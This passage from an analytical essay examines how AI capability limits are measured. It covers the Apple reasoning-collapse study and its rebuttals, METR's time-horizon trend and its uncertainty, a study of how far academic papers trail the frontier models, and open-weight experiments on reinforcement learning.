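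Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listing a Claude model as co-author. He later said he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but one of its objections was correct and serious. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of characters must cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple study included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

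Lawsen's other main objection, that the models ran out of room to write down all the moves, explains less than many readers assumed. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. A complete answer would exceed the limit only at 13 or more disks, or at 12 if the model worked out every move in its reasoning and then wrote the list again, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy had already fallen to about zero by ten disks.

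Small errors account for more of the drop. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves the Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. The graph looks like a sudden collapse, though the model is no worse at any single move. But this does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles. Some wrote that they would not list every move, and a grader cannot distinguish this from inability. Lawsen reported that the models he tried wrote a correct short program to print the 15-disk solution when he asked for one.

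Later experiments partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave models only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, the models still struggled at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Then, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move per call and chose each move by a vote across repeated calls.

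The Apple study showed that particular models could not reliably write out long solutions in a single reply, which is useful to know for anyone who needs such solutions. It also drew a broader conclusion about a type of model, but supporting that conclusion would have required varying how the models were trained.

### Old failures beside later scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October snapshot solved 16.0% of AIME 2024 problems. Four months later, Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported that it solved 23.3% without extended reasoning and 61.3% with it. Since the two models have the same pretraining loss, the gain almost certainly came from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning. Anthropic has since dropped AIME as too easy, and the counterexample on invariant subspaces is far harder than any school competition problem.

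Progress on OSWorld, the test of ordinary computer work, took longer. Anthropic's best result with the October snapshot was 22%, compared with about 72% for people. On a corrected version of the test, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

These scores show that the 2024 results were not a limit on language models in general. They do not show that the October snapshot could have done much better, because other models achieved them. They are also consistent with the narrower claim that pretraining followed by the kind of later training used in 2024 would not have produced a model that was strong at competition mathematics. GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining but no extended reasoning, is some evidence for this claim.

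### METR's time-horizon trend

A single benchmark can't show a long trend if models soon reach its maximum. METR's time horizon avoids this for longer by measuring tasks in human working time. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

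| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Just under an hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The latest figure comes from METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

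Time horizons have been growing faster than informed forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 made her forecast look much too cautious.

A time horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model can do a week of a person's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and security, with clear instructions and automatic grading. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but had very different lengths. Much of the data in the follow-up,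 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), was less reliable than in the original study.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons were already imprecise in 2025 and have since become less precise. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added much longer ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

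The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Counting back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the old doubling rate, the best models passed through the easy stretch between about 2022 and 2024. Some of the growth in those years was therefore less impressive than it looked, and the growth since then has been harder to achieve.

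Older models increasingly drop out of such comparisons. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. One reason it gave was that some of the others were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

The trend is good evidence that, up to November 2026, models had not reached a ceiling on software tasks that a program can grade. Results look weaker on work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may explain the difference. It is still unclear whether models' judgement will improve more slowly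 or just started improving later.

### Papers about old models, conclusions about "AI"

Many claims about what AI cannot do come from academic papers, which take months or years to appear. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in those papers trail the best ones available. They searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to narrow 112,303 candidates to 18,574 that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. They then used Epoch AI's public capability index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

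The median paper in a sample of 12,668 was 10.45 index points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

The 10.45-point gap is less certain than it looks, because only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the rest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful about choosing models, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures. The search probably missed around 40% of relevant papers.

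Weak test settings can add to the effect of using an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of a test each retain 90% of what the best system could do, and the losses are independent, only 39% remains. Their worked example for SWE-bench Verified gives 12%, but this figure is hard to interpret, partly because the factor labelled "scaffold" also includes a change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

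Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. A paper's age weakens some findings more than others. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could summarise a medical record accurately in 2024, a stronger model probably can too, but a reader in 2026 can learn very little about current models from its failure at the same task.

### What open weights can and cannot settle

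Researchers often use open-weight models to test claims about training rather than about one product. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such models before and after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original pretrained models solved more when given hundreds. This suggested that reinforcement learning made solutions the models could already produce more likely without adding new ones, which would put a ceiling on the method behind most of the recent gains.

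In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) then trained a small open-weight model for much longer. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed on every attempt, so the apparent ceiling depended partly on how long training ran. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done either experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because both need the weights from before and after training.

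Open-weight models also let outsiders study scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* covers thousands of public models and estimates the best score that developers can reliably reach on each task with a given amount of compute. For most tasks this limit stayed stable over time, which is about as close as outsiders have come to measuring a ceiling. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where the limit rose over time, so the earlier limit was not a permanent ceiling.

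The usual objection to studying open-weight models instead is that they trail the best closed ones, so a limit found in them may already be out of date. This lag matters a lot for claims about the most that AI can do, but much less for claims about mechanism, since a method that works in a small model has at least been shown to work. Few outsiders can afford the largest training runs, even if they have all of a model's weights.

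Access to a single model's weights also doesn't establish its capability ceiling. With a copy of the October snapshot, researchers could have checked the figure of 175 billion parameters in minutes and fine-tuned the model on the tasks it failed. But they would have had to develop further training themselves to discover that it would raise a similar pretrained model's AIME score from 16.0% to 61.3%.
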